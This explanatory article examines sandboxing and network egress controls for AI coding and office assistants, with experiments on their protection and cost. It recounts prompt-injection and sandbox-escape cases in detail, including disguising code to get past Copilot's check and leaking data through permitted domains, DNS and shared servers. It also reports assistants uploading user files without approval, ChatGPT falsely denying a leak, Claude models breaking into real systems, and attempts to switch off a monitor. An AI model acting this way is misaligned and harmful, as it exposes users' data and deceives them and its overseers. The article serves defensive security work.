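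Google's reasoning has some merit. Companies have to decide what to fix first, and a flaw that depends on the victim trusting a hostile project is less urgent than one an attacker can use against anyone at any time. But programmers constantly open other people's projects, and Pillar replied that a poisoned project is the everyday risk these assistants introduce. The sandbox is also meant to limit the damage after an injection succeeds, so if flaws that require an injection count as minor, nearly every sandbox flaw does.

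Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of hand-off between programs, so it benefits if companies worry about the problem. Still, the vendors fixed five of the seven flaws, which suggests they took the findings seriously.

### How isolated is an injection?

Claude Code's list of protected files guards against several routes that Cohen and colleagues describe, including editor settings, hooks and Git's configuration. But the assistant can write to any other file in the same folder, so Anthropic has to keep updating the list as other companies' tools change.

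No such list can protect the project's own code, because the developer wants the assistant to change it. The sandbox will therefore let a hijacked assistant add something harmful to a build script. If the developer later runs that script in an ordinary terminal, it runs with the developer's full access. OpenAI warns about this in its Codex documentation, and Anthropic now acknowledges that code can be modified in any sandbox with a writable project folder. A virtual machine has the same weakness if it shares that folder with the host.

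The sandbox therefore confines a command while it runs, as long as its settings are right and the command stays inside, so "fully isolated" is too strong. Anthropic's wording has become more cautious. In May 2026 the company still promised in its documentation that after a successful injection "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure", although the same page listed several limitations. By October it was describing the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

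In July 2026, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had shown how Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, could escape its sandbox and reach files on a Mac. Anthropic had only partially mitigated the problem.

Developers can reduce the remaining risk by running the project's other tools inside the same boundary as the assistant. If the editor's helpers and the build scripts share a container with no valuable credentials, a harmful file gives access to less. Developers can also review changes before running them elsewhere, but this is unrealistic when an assistant edits hundreds of files a day. Cohen and colleagues want products to record which files the assistant wrote and to ask before it changes anything that runs automatically. Reviewers could then focus on the few files that matter most.

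### Sandlock's fixed rules and supervisor

Some safe limits are hard to set in advance because they depend on what the assistant decides to do. For example, installing a package may require network access, but testing it afterwards does not. Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's Linux sandbox, divides the work accordingly.

Sandlock gives the kernel the rules that don't depend on what happens during the run, such as which folders a program may read. The kernel enforces these rules alone, with little delay. Other decisions go to a supervisor, a small trusted program outside the sandbox. The supervisor can check which address a program is trying to contact, or withdraw network access for the rest of the run once it detects that the installation has finished.

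A well-known weakness of such supervisors is that a program can change a request after the supervisor checks it but before the kernel acts on it. When a program asks to connect to an address, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses that copy to connect, so later changes to the original have no effect. Sandlock refuses any request it cannot decide on without leaving this gap.

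The supervisor can also see a command's name and options, but Wang and Zheng do not rely on these to contain an attack, since a hostile program can use another name. They treat a suspicious command as a reason to tighten the kernel's rules. This avoids the mistake behind the Codex flaw, where a familiar name was enough for a command to be trusted.

The measured overhead is small. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command on a Linux workstation. Docker took about 44 times as long to run the same trivial command, or roughly a quarter of a second. That delay adds up if an assistant starts a new container for each of dozens of commands a minute, though keeping one container open would avoid most of it. In a test with the database Redis, Sandlock handled 75,200 write requests a second, against 75,500 without a sandbox, while Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed.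 Sandlock was slower than Docker at sending small network messages when the supervisor had to check each one, but the check added only about 35 microseconds to a round trip, too little to notice in a request to a website.

There is less evidence that Sandlock stops attacks. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden folder or contact an unlisted site, and Sandlock behaved as intended in all ten. These checks confirm that the rules work in ordinary conditions, but they don't show whether Sandlock would withstand someone trying to defeat it. Sandlock also shares the host's kernel and requires a recent version of Linux. Wang and Zheng still recommend small virtual machines for running hostile programs from many different customers.

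Sandlock can hold a program's file changes in a separate layer until the developer or another program accepts or discards them. This helps with the problem of files that another program runs later, because the editor outside the sandbox would not load new settings until they had been approved. A reviewer could still approve a harmful change by mistake, and discarding the files does not recall data that the program has already sent over the network.

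Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions. For the office manager, one stage could read strangers' emails without network access, then pass its results to a second stage that has network access but cannot open the mailbox. A hijacked first stage could not contact an attacker directly, but it could still put false or private information into its results.

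## Limiting a sandbox's network access

Suppose one of the office manager's invoices is in euros. The program that adds up the invoices now needs an exchange rate, so the sandbox has to let the program contact one website without letting it send the invoices anywhere else.

### From the program to the website

Sandboxes usually limit network access with a proxy, a program that receives network requests and passes on those that its rules allow. The proxy runs outside the sandbox so that a hijacked assistant's commands cannot change the rules. In Anthropic's Claude Code, sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through a local socket that connects to the proxy.

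When the program requests `rates.example`, the proxy finds that name in its allow-list, connects to the site and relays data in both directions. If the program requested `attacker.example`, the proxy would refuse or, in Claude Code, ask the developer whether to permit the new site.

Many programs find the proxy through a setting that they can ignore. Anthropic warns that the built-in request function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, ignores this setting by default. In Claude Code's sandbox the connection then fails, which is safe but may confuse the developer. Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes, avoids the problem by redirecting traffic without relying on the program's settings. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes a firewall on the host that receives the sandbox's outgoing connections even if the program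 isn't set up to use it.

### What the proxy can see

Most websites use TLS, the encryption indicated by `https` at the start of an address. At the start of a connection, the program sends the site's name unencrypted, because one server may host many sites and needs the name to select the right one. The rest of the request is encrypted.

| Information | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
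| Site's name | As the program states it at the start | Also as it appears inside the request |
| Page or function requested | Hidden | Visible |
| Account or key used | Hidden | Visible |
| Data sent | Approximate size only | Visible |

By default, neither Claude Code's proxy nor Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic to an ordinary permitted site, so both rely on the program to state the site's name correctly. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* and Anthropic both warn about domain fronting, in which a program states a permitted name at the start of the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. This can work when the same hosting company serves both sites. Many hosting companies reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall blocks them only if the customer writes a rule for it. Customers can also reduce the risk by permitting only names whose servers host no other sites.

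To check the contents of a request, the proxy has to impersonate the destination site. It shows the program a certificate (a file used to verify a site's identity) that the sandbox accepts, reads the request, then encrypts it again for the real site. Vercel creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and decrypts traffic only for sites where the customer has set detailed rules.

Decrypting traffic at the proxy takes extra setup, because programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates reject the proxy's certificate until someone configures them. It also adds risk, because every password and document passes through the proxy in readable form, and an attacker who took it over could read them all. Checking a site's name without decrypting the traffic is probably enough for an exchange-rate site, but usually not for a site that accepts uploads.

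### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without network limits, a hijacked assistant could send out any file it can read. It could also gain network access by changing something outside the sandbox if its file access isn't limited. Two attacks on Microsoft's assistants in 2026 each illustrate one of these risks.

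Microsoft designed Copilot Cowork's sandbox to stop code from contacting untrusted servers, but PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a flaw that let code do so. In the demonstration, a user asked Cowork to compare two documents using a skill found online. Cowork produced a full comparison, while a script bundled with the skill took commands from the attacker's server and sent back the results.

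Code inside the sandbox could already use the services connected to the user's account, including Outlook email, SharePoint files, plugins and the chat history, so the attacker did not need to break out. Pressing the stop button ended the assistant's turn but left background processes running, so the attack could continue. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August.

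Microsoft 365 Copilot writes and runs Python code to work on spreadsheets and documents, in a container without network access. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how researchers at the data security company Rubrik escaped from this container. Copilot declined to run code that seemed to be inspecting its surroundings, but the researchers could get past this check by disguising the code's purpose. They then gained full control of the container and got out to the host, from which they could open a channel to an attacker.

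The attack, called ChatMate, started with a malicious document. Once it had worked, the attacker could remotely type questions into the victim's Copilot session, read the complete answers and decide what to ask next. They could therefore search the victim's Microsoft 365 data much as the victim would. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Rubrik found it in February 2026 and Microsoft patched it by mid-March (Villamil, 2026, *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*).

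Microsoft had assumed that code without a network connection could not communicate with anyone. That held only while the code stayed in the container.

### An approved service with many customers

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only a short list of sites. The list included Anthropic's API, which programs use to access the company's services. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's preview release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the API would accept stolen files.

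In the demonstration, the user connected a folder of property records to Cowork and uploaded a document that posed as a skill. Hidden text in the document supplied a key for the attacker's Anthropic account, and the hijacked assistant used that key to upload one of the user's files without asking for approval. The file was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. The attacker could have used the same method to take other files that Cowork could read.

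Anthropic had assumed that data sent to Anthropic would stay with the user. The allow-list ensured that the request went to Anthropic, but the key determined which Anthropic customer received the file. Superhuman's trust in the Google Docs domain had failed for much the same reason.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for the main demonstration. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records to an attacker's account. Two successful attacks are too few to estimate a success rate, but the second shows that switching to Opus 4.5 would not have made the attack impossible.

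Rehberger had reported the weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. After the January disclosure, Anthropic began updating Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

Anthropic's eventual fix was a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to that virtual machine (InfoQ, 2026). An upload with anyone else's key now fails, even though the destination is still on the allowlist. The proxy also blocks certain instructions that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another site. Anthropic concludes in its own account, which Forkast summarises, that every function on an allowed domain is open to attack.

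Willison (2026) quotes a principle from that account: "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". This is a good reason to keep the user's keys outside the sandbox, but doing so would not have prevented the Cowork attack, because the attacker's document contained a key. As well as protecting the user's keys, a proxy has to reject any others.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. This is weaker than running it outside, because a program that took full control of the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. Pluto Security describes a further filter on the host. In July 2026 the security company Armadin found that it could run commands with full control inside Cowork's virtual machine on Windows and override the allow-list, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). Anthropic does not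 consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be running code on the user's computer.

That is a reasonable answer for prompt injection, since a hijacked assistant confined to the virtual machine does not start with that access. It is less reassuring for a company whose security software monitors the computer but not the virtual machine.

Cowork's web search and web fetch tools also bypass its egress controls, including the allow-list, as the Cloud Security Alliance points out. They depend on a link filter instead. Anthropic documents the bypass, but an administrator who has cut the allow-list down to three sites could easily miss it.

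### An approved server that contacts another

Vercel's firewall was designed on the assumption that a sandbox could leak data only to servers it contacted. On 12 October 2026, the AI security startup AIR published an attack that could leak data without the sandbox contacting the attacker's server directly. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could send a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. While handling the certificate, that server could send a request containing the stolen data to a server the attacker controlled.

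The attack could expose credentials and other sensitive information in the sandbox. The virtual machine worked as intended, and in a sense so did the firewall, since the connection was to a permitted site. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw but could not rule it out.

Vercel had no fix when Smalley reported the flaw on 13 October. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to repair the flaw. Microsoft had an easier task after EchoLeak, an earlier attack in which a Teams service forwarded stolen email. Microsoft owned the service and could change it, whereas Vercel does not run the servers that its customers choose to allow.

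Vercel already knew about the general problem. In August, Tuttle had listed several network paths that designers overlook, including a trusted package service that an attacker turns into a relay. He also recommended keeping credentials outside the sandbox and adding them to requests at the firewall. AIR's method could have taken fewer secrets from a customer who did this, though the user's files would still have been at risk.

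### Services that keep the sandbox running

A sandbox with no internet access still needs some outside services, perhaps to look up the numerical addresses of servers or install software packages. Designers tend to regard these services as background infrastructure, but researchers at the security company Check Point found leaks through two of them in ChatGPT.

OpenAI runs ChatGPT's code in containers designed to block requests to the internet. Ordinary connections failed, but the containers could still use the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a site's name into a numerical address. A DNS lookup passes from server to server until it reaches one that has the answer, which the domain's owner can run. The lookup can therefore carry information to the owner, and the reply can carry information back to the container.

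Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrates the flaw with a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. The attacker's server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment, which may be more useful to a thief than the raw results. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

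ChatGPT normally requires the user's approval before sending data to an outside service. In this attack it did not, because the model treated the container as unable to send data out. The attack could expose messages, uploaded files and the model's conclusions, and it let an attacker run commands in the container. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

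The later flaw, which became public in September, involved an internal server rather than the internet. ChatGPT's containers obtained software packages from this server. OpenAI prevented containers belonging to different accounts from contacting each other, but they could all reach the server. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that any container could attach notes to the packages there, which any other container could read. Check Point's researchers described the result as a "shared clipboard".

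An attacker with an ordinary ChatGPT account could leave commands on the server and collect the results there. The victim's session first needed an instruction to check the server. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), that instruction could come from a prompt the victim pasted, a shared conversation or a customised version of ChatGPT. The victim's next ordinary message then triggered the hidden task, and ChatGPT answered the message as usual.

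The data the attacker could get depended on which apps the victim had connected, and in the demonstration it was email from Gmail. OpenAI had assumed that separating the containers also separated the accounts. OpenAI has since shut down the server involved, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point completed its report.

An allow-list of websites could not have detected this attack, because the stolen email stayed within OpenAI's systems until the attacker read it in another account. A list that applied only to ordinary connections would also have missed the DNS flaw.

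### Starting with no network

Blocking all traffic unless someone permits it is common, but not always the default. Codex starts this way on a developer's computer. Vercel's sandboxes start with unrestricted internet access, and customers have to choose the `deny-all` mode to block all traffic, including DNS lookups. If they write a list of permitted destinations instead, the firewall blocks everything else, and an empty list blocks everything.

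Docker's *Policies* describes three network settings for Docker Sandboxes, the company's product for running programming assistants. One has no restrictions. "Balanced" blocks traffic by default but permits AI companies, package managers, code-hosting sites and common cloud services. "Locked Down" blocks everything, including the service that runs the model, so an assistant that depends on a cloud model cannot work until the developer makes an exception.

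The Balanced setting will suit most developers, but many of the services it permits accept uploads from millions of customers, so using it could repeat the mistake Anthropic made with its own API. Locked Down avoids this, but it takes some setting up and causes a new interruption whenever the task changes.

Even a sandbox with a strict list of allowed sites may permit DNS lookups. E2B, which runs its sandboxes in small virtual machines, lets them contact Google's public DNS server by default and acknowledges that this leaves a gap. Developers can remove the server from the settings, and sites on the list will still work because E2B reads the requested name and makes the connection itself. Vercel applies its list of domains to DNS lookups as well as connections, but a customer who permits only ranges of IP addresses leaves lookups unrestricted.

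Network access can also be temporary. A Vercel customer can let a sandbox install packages and download data, then switch it to `deny-all` before any untrusted code runs. For the office manager, the sandbox could fetch the exchange rate first and open the invoices only after losing its connection. It is important to check that the switch worked, because Vercel warns that an update made when no session is running only saves the new policy for later.

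Network restrictions also have to work in practice. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated test environments to the internet. These cases were not prompt injections.

### Permission for one account or one action

Anthropic has deployed a session token in Cowork that ties a destination to an account. The web version of Claude Code goes further by also restricting actions, with a proxy that lets Git push changes only to the permitted branch. These rules suit services that the vendor knows well. For every other service, somebody has to understand what it can do and write a new rule.

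Vercel lets customers write such rules themselves, for example to permit one type of request to one part of a site. A rule that adds a key to requests for one part of a site still lets requests for the other parts through, without the key. To block those, the customer has to add a final rule that rejects everything the earlier ones did not cover. Vercel repeats this warning several times in its documentation, which suggests that customers get it wrong.

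NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandbox for the OpenClaw agent, limits which programs can contact each destination. According to Lasso Security, which examined an early test version, the default rules let only two named programs contact GitHub, so code that the assistant has just written cannot contact it directly. Restricting which program can send a file does not control whose account receives it, however. Underhill (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*, reports that Lasso's researchers could still steal data through trusted tools and approved connections.

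A proxy that adds keys to requests must also restrict where it sends them. Docker Sandboxes did not do this properly until 30 November 2026. When a developer approved a kit, a third-party package for setting up an agent, Docker recorded which sites could receive the developer's keys. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker did not check the destinations again on later runs. If an attacker issued a malicious update to the kit, Docker would add the real key to a request to the attacker's server without asking the developer.

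Docker had assumed that an approved kit would keep using the approved sites. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, version 0.55.0 fixes it. Developers who used third-party kits before that version should review their old approvals, and cancel their keys if they find anything suspicious.

The mechanism meant to protect keys failed. The sandbox never held the key, as intended, but the attacker could still obtain it.

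### Separate servers and outside records

The most direct fix for ChatGPT's shared package server would be a separate server for each customer, but this remains a proposal. OpenAI has confirmed that it shut down one server. That closes the known route but does not show how OpenAI now separates accounts. Check Point warns that other companies' assistants may have the same design.

Running a full package server for every customer would be expensive, and most customers need the same packages. It would be cheaper to keep one shared server and prevent containers from writing to it. Containers need to download packages, but an ordinary user's container probably doesn't need to attach notes to them.

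Companies can already keep records of network traffic outside the sandbox, where a hijacked assistant cannot erase them. Anthropic recommends logging all traffic at the proxy. Vercel lets customers forward requests through their own proxy, which can record the request and the reply. In both cases, the customer has to set up the logging.

The value of these records depends on which traffic passes through the proxy and whether the proxy decrypts it. A proxy that decrypts traffic would record the attack on Claude Cowork as an upload with an unfamiliar key. Otherwise, the record would show only a connection to Anthropic, which Cowork makes all the time. A record of AIR's attack on Vercel would name only the approved server, since the request to the attacker came from somewhere else.

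Docker's logs had a different fault. They did not show that Docker had added a key to the request, so a developer who checked them would have seen traffic that looked legitimate. A useful log would record each time the proxy adds a key and where it sends the key, but not the key itself. This would not stop the theft, but the developer would know which key to cancel.

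## Experiments on how well the defences work and what they cost

Recording outgoing requests is also a good way to measure leaks in an experiment, because it can detect a leak even if the assistant's answer gives no sign of one. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant a secret and asked it to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions. They then checked which requests reached a server acting as the attacker's.

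### Harmless answers after a leak

The assistant used Qwen2.5 7B, which is a small model by the standards of commercial assistants. It has about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The software fetched each page and put its title, description and text into the model's input. The user always asked for a summary of the page.

Lan and colleagues placed the injection in one of four parts of the page. The assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and the injection told it to send the secret either whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, which makes 480 runs. Their main measure was

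P(egress) = runs in which at least one request reached the attacker's server ÷ all runs.

The assistant contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs with injected pages (88.1%). It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the injections were responsible.

P(egress) measures how often the assistant contacted the server, whether or not the request contained the secret. When the injected instructions were to send the whole secret at once, the assistant contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and its first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs. When the instructions were to send the secret in pieces, the assistant contacted the server in only 185 of 240 runs, probably because it had more steps to get wrong.

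In 95% of the successful attacks, or about 400 runs, the final answer looked harmless. The office manager would have seen an ordinary summary, written after the assistant had made the tool call and the software had sent the request. Output sanitisation would have found nothing to remove, and a person reading the answer would not have noticed the attack.

The 88.1% comes from tests that Lan and colleagues deliberately made easy for the attacker, so it is not a forecast for commercial products. They put the secret directly in the model's input and included only minimal instructions from the developer. They did not test commercial assistants, partly to avoid breaking the companies' terms of service. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks on much stronger models succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts.

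### Warnings compared with an allow-list

Lan and colleagues then added defences one at a time, with 30 runs for each. They used only the attack that injected a request for the whole secret into the page's text.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Warning in the system prompt | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Delimiters around the web content | 30 of 30 (100%) |
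| Warning and delimiters | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
| Domain allow-list | 0 of 30 (0%) |

The warning, which told the model to treat web content as data and never to follow instructions in it, helped somewhat. Delimiters marking the start and end of the untrusted text had no effect on their own. Using both worked slightly better than the warning alone, but the difference was three runs and could easily be chance.

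The allow-list contained four domains. With the list in place, the model was hijacked as thoroughly as before and tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the software blocked every attempt.

Three other filters also scored 0%, but these results are much less convincing. One filter blocked certain types of address and words that suggest theft. At least one of those words was part of the address format the researchers used in their tests, so the filter may have blocked the test addresses because of the name they chose. The result is weak evidence of how well the filter would block addresses without such words.

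The other two filters inspected the data in each request. One looked for terms such as "password", and the other for strings that seemed random, as keys often do. The model attempted to send data in only seven runs with the first filter and in none with the second. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when it is monitored. But they describe a filter that acts after the model has written the request, and they mention nothing that would have told the model about it. Attempts should therefore have been about as common as without a defence. Something else probably differed between the conditions, and the drop in attempts can't be credited to the filters.

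### How much 0 out of 30 rules out

A defence can score 0 out of 30 and still fail fairly often. If a fraction *p* of attacks succeeds, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 30 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

At 95% confidence, then, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9.5%.

For an allow-list, this calculation misses the main uncertainty, which is whether data can leak through a permitted service. The list is a fixed rule, so if the software works, a request to an unlisted domain should fail every time. All 30 runs used a domain that the researchers chose to be "unambiguously outside a reasonable allowlist". A thousand more runs with that domain would not have revealed the weakness behind EchoLeak, where a permitted service forwarded the data. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that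 attackers could go through legitimate sites.

They also did not measure how much ordinary work the list would prevent. An assistant that can contact only four domains is safe from many attacks but could not look up most of the office manager's suppliers.

### An impossible result for split data

A filter that looks for a whole secret in one request can miss a secret sent in pieces. To measure this, Lan and colleagues defined Leak@*k* as the share of runs in which sensitive data appeared in the first *k* requests. For split data, they report a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8%.

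This cannot happen under the paper's own definition. If the first request contains sensitive data, it counts towards both Leak@1 and Leak@3, so Leak@3 must be at least as high as Leak@1.

Leak@1 also looks doubtful. It counts any fragment of the secret, and the assistant contacted the attacker's server in 77% of the split-data runs, yet the first request was recorded as containing a fragment in only 26.3%. The scoring software may have failed to recognise short fragments. The paper's claim that splitting the data reduces the leak from a single request by 73% depends on this figure, so the claim is best left aside. P(egress) is unaffected because it does not depend on recognising fragments.

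### The same leak in different words

Testing only one wording of an attack can give a very misleading picture of a model's resistance. *The Framing Gap* tested five paraphrases of one injection, all aimed at the same leak, on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with ten trials each. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 45 percentage points. GPT-4o had refused a plainly worded version every time.

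An attacker can try several paraphrases, so the average success rate understates the risk. If an attacker picked three of the five paraphrases at random, the chance that at least one would work was about 96%. A developer who tested only the plain version would have concluded that the model was safe.

The developer's wording of the confidentiality rule mattered almost as much. With an ordinary rule, a set of reworded attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time. When the researchers listed forbidden behaviours and added a general ban on sending the secret in any form, the rate fell to 0%. With the list alone, it was 48.8%. A developer would find it hard to predict which of these sensible-looking rules would work.

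An allow-list checks whether a destination is on a list, so a more persuasive injection gains the attacker nothing. This is a strong argument for limits outside the model. *The Framing Gap* gives attacks against such a list a success rate of 0% "by construction", meaning that the figure follows from the rule and is not an experimental finding.

However, a defence can run outside the model and still fail. The researchers also tried a filter that searched outgoing requests for the secret. Because the filter still depended on what the model wrote, it failed when the model disguised the secret in a way the filter did not recognise.

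### What restrictions cost when nobody attacks

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of sandbox-style limits. They gave programming assistants 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of jobs that people do by typing commands, such as compiling software or setting up a server. They tested 12 pairings of a model with the program that gives it tools, such as Claude Code or Codex. Each pairing attempted every task three times under each of three policies.

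The loosest policy gave the assistant administrator rights, an open internet connection and permission to change any file. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strictest policy combined three kinds of restriction:

- **Files:** the assistant could write only to its working folders, temporary folders and a few others, but it could still read files everywhere.
- **Privileges:** it ran as an ordinary user and had no way to gain further rights.
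- **Network:** a proxy allowed 205 domain entries, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code, plus the service that ran the model.

Averaged over the 12 pairings, the assistants completed about 74% of tasks under the loosest policy, 61% under the middle one and 59% under the strictest. Most of the drop therefore came with the removal of administrator rights, and the additional limits lowered completion by only about two more percentage points. That difference does not exactly measure the effect of the network list, because the policies overlap and an ordinary user already cannot change system files. Still, it suggests that a company whose assistants already run without administrator rights might lose little by adding a list of this size.

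Under the strictest policy, every pairing succeeded less often and cost more. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its costs rose by 21%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase, 16%, and its success rate fell by 18 points. With only three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little.

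Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code after the normal installation failed. Assistants rarely gave up. More often, they ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution.

Some of the loss was unavoidable because the strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. Six of these required writing to a protected place. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. A few automatic checks were also too narrow because they looked for a finished program only in its usual location. Correcting the check for one task raised its success rate under the strictest policy from 0% to 80.6%. The headline losses are slightly too high because they do not include these corrections.

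A company could predict much of the drop in an assistant's success by running its routine scripts inside a new sandbox before deploying the assistant there. Davidovich and colleagues did something similar when they ran the standard solution that Terminal-Bench supplies for each task under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, the assistants' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

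### Blocked actions and policy compliance

*Permission Denied* has no score for policy compliance. The operating system enforced the limits, and the assistants' only notice of a limit was the error they got when an action failed.

Davidovich and colleagues instead counted blocked actions. Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete records contained at least one. The network limits blocked actions in 500 trials, the privilege limits in 283 and the file limits in 158. Trials that ran into the network limits had an average of 10.5 blocked requests, but software for installing packages often retries by itself, so this figure is weak evidence of what the model was trying to do. A blocked action is also not disobedience if the assistant had no way of knowing the rule.

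Davidovich and colleagues say they measured the cost of the restrictions, not their effectiveness as security. The list's cost is low partly because it permits so much. Its 205 entries include code-hosting sites and large cloud services where strangers can open accounts. The four-entry list in *Silent Egress* was tested against attacks, but nobody measured its cost. Testing one list for both cost and security would be useful.

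### Permissions drawn from the user's request

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both the protection and the drawbacks of Argus, a program that works in the Linux kernel, where it can pause an operation before it takes effect. For example, it pauses network transmissions and changes to files outside the project folder.

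Argus uses a language model to help decide what to permit, whereas an ordinary sandbox has fixed limits. The model first lists the files and sites named in the user's request. Fixed rules then settle the clear cases, and a second call to a language model judges operations the rules don't cover, such as contacting a site the user never mentioned. The results therefore reflect mistakes in these judgements as well as the strength of the kernel's enforcement, so they don't measure how well a sandbox with fixed limits works.

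The attack scenarios used real commands. Kashyap and colleagues decided whether an attack had worked by looking for a trace it would leave, such as a particular file, and ignored Argus's own alerts. They ran each scenario five times and applied a demanding standard, counting the attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Successful attacks without Argus | Successful attacks with Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
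|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The detailed results show that the GPT-5.1 figure with Argus includes 15 attempts to switch Argus off, which the figure without Argus leaves out. On the 111 scenarios that both figures cover, the rate with Argus would be 44.1%, still less than half the rate without Argus.

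Argus reduced completion of the user's tasks by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, partly because it stops just the offending process and lets the assistant continue. Delimiters made no difference for GPT-5.1, as in *Silent Egress*. A warning made almost no difference, although it had helped somewhat in that experiment. About 97% of attacks still succeeded with delimiters, and 96% with a warning.

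Argus stopped attacks that ran unusual commands well. It did much worse when the injection was in a web page, a file or search results and led to actions that resembled normal work. Between 53% and 80% of those attacks still succeeded for every model except Claude Opus 4.7. The kernel can detect that a program is reading a file or contacting a site, but a legitimate task may need the same operation.

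Kashyap and colleagues also wrote six scenarios that probed Argus's rules for approving connections. With Claude Opus 4.7, three of the six attacks succeeded without Argus and none succeeded with it. With GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, three succeeded whether or not Argus was used, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the number rose from two to three when Argus was added. Six scenarios are far too few to give a reliable rate, but they give no reason to expect the average improvement to hold against an attacker who has studied the defence. None of the 60 attempts to switch Argus off succeeded.

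### Experiments, vulnerability reports and vendor statements

In the *Silent Egress* experiment, an allow-list blocked every attempt to get data out because the attempts used an unlisted domain. The report on EchoLeak describes an attack that got data out of Microsoft's product despite its allow-list by using a listed domain.

Experiments can give a success rate, compare several defences under the same conditions and measure their drawbacks, but they cover only the attacks the researchers thought to include and the harm they recorded. Lan and colleagues recorded network requests, so their method would not detect the sandbox flaws that Pillar found, in which a trusted program later acted on a file the assistant had written.

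Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, used the US National Vulnerability Database to confirm several reports of vulnerabilities in real products. One of them, CVE-2026-21852, concerned Claude Code. The program asks users whether they trust a project, and this protection depended on the project being unable to do harm before they answered. But a malicious project could send out data while loading, including the user's Anthropic API keys. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65.

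A single case like this is enough to disprove a claim that a product is fully isolated, but it can't show how often attacks succeed, because researchers seldom report their failed attempts. A product with many reported flaws may be badly designed, or it may just be popular with researchers. Many reports also come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to exaggerate, although a fix from the affected product's vendor is a fairly good sign that the problem was real.

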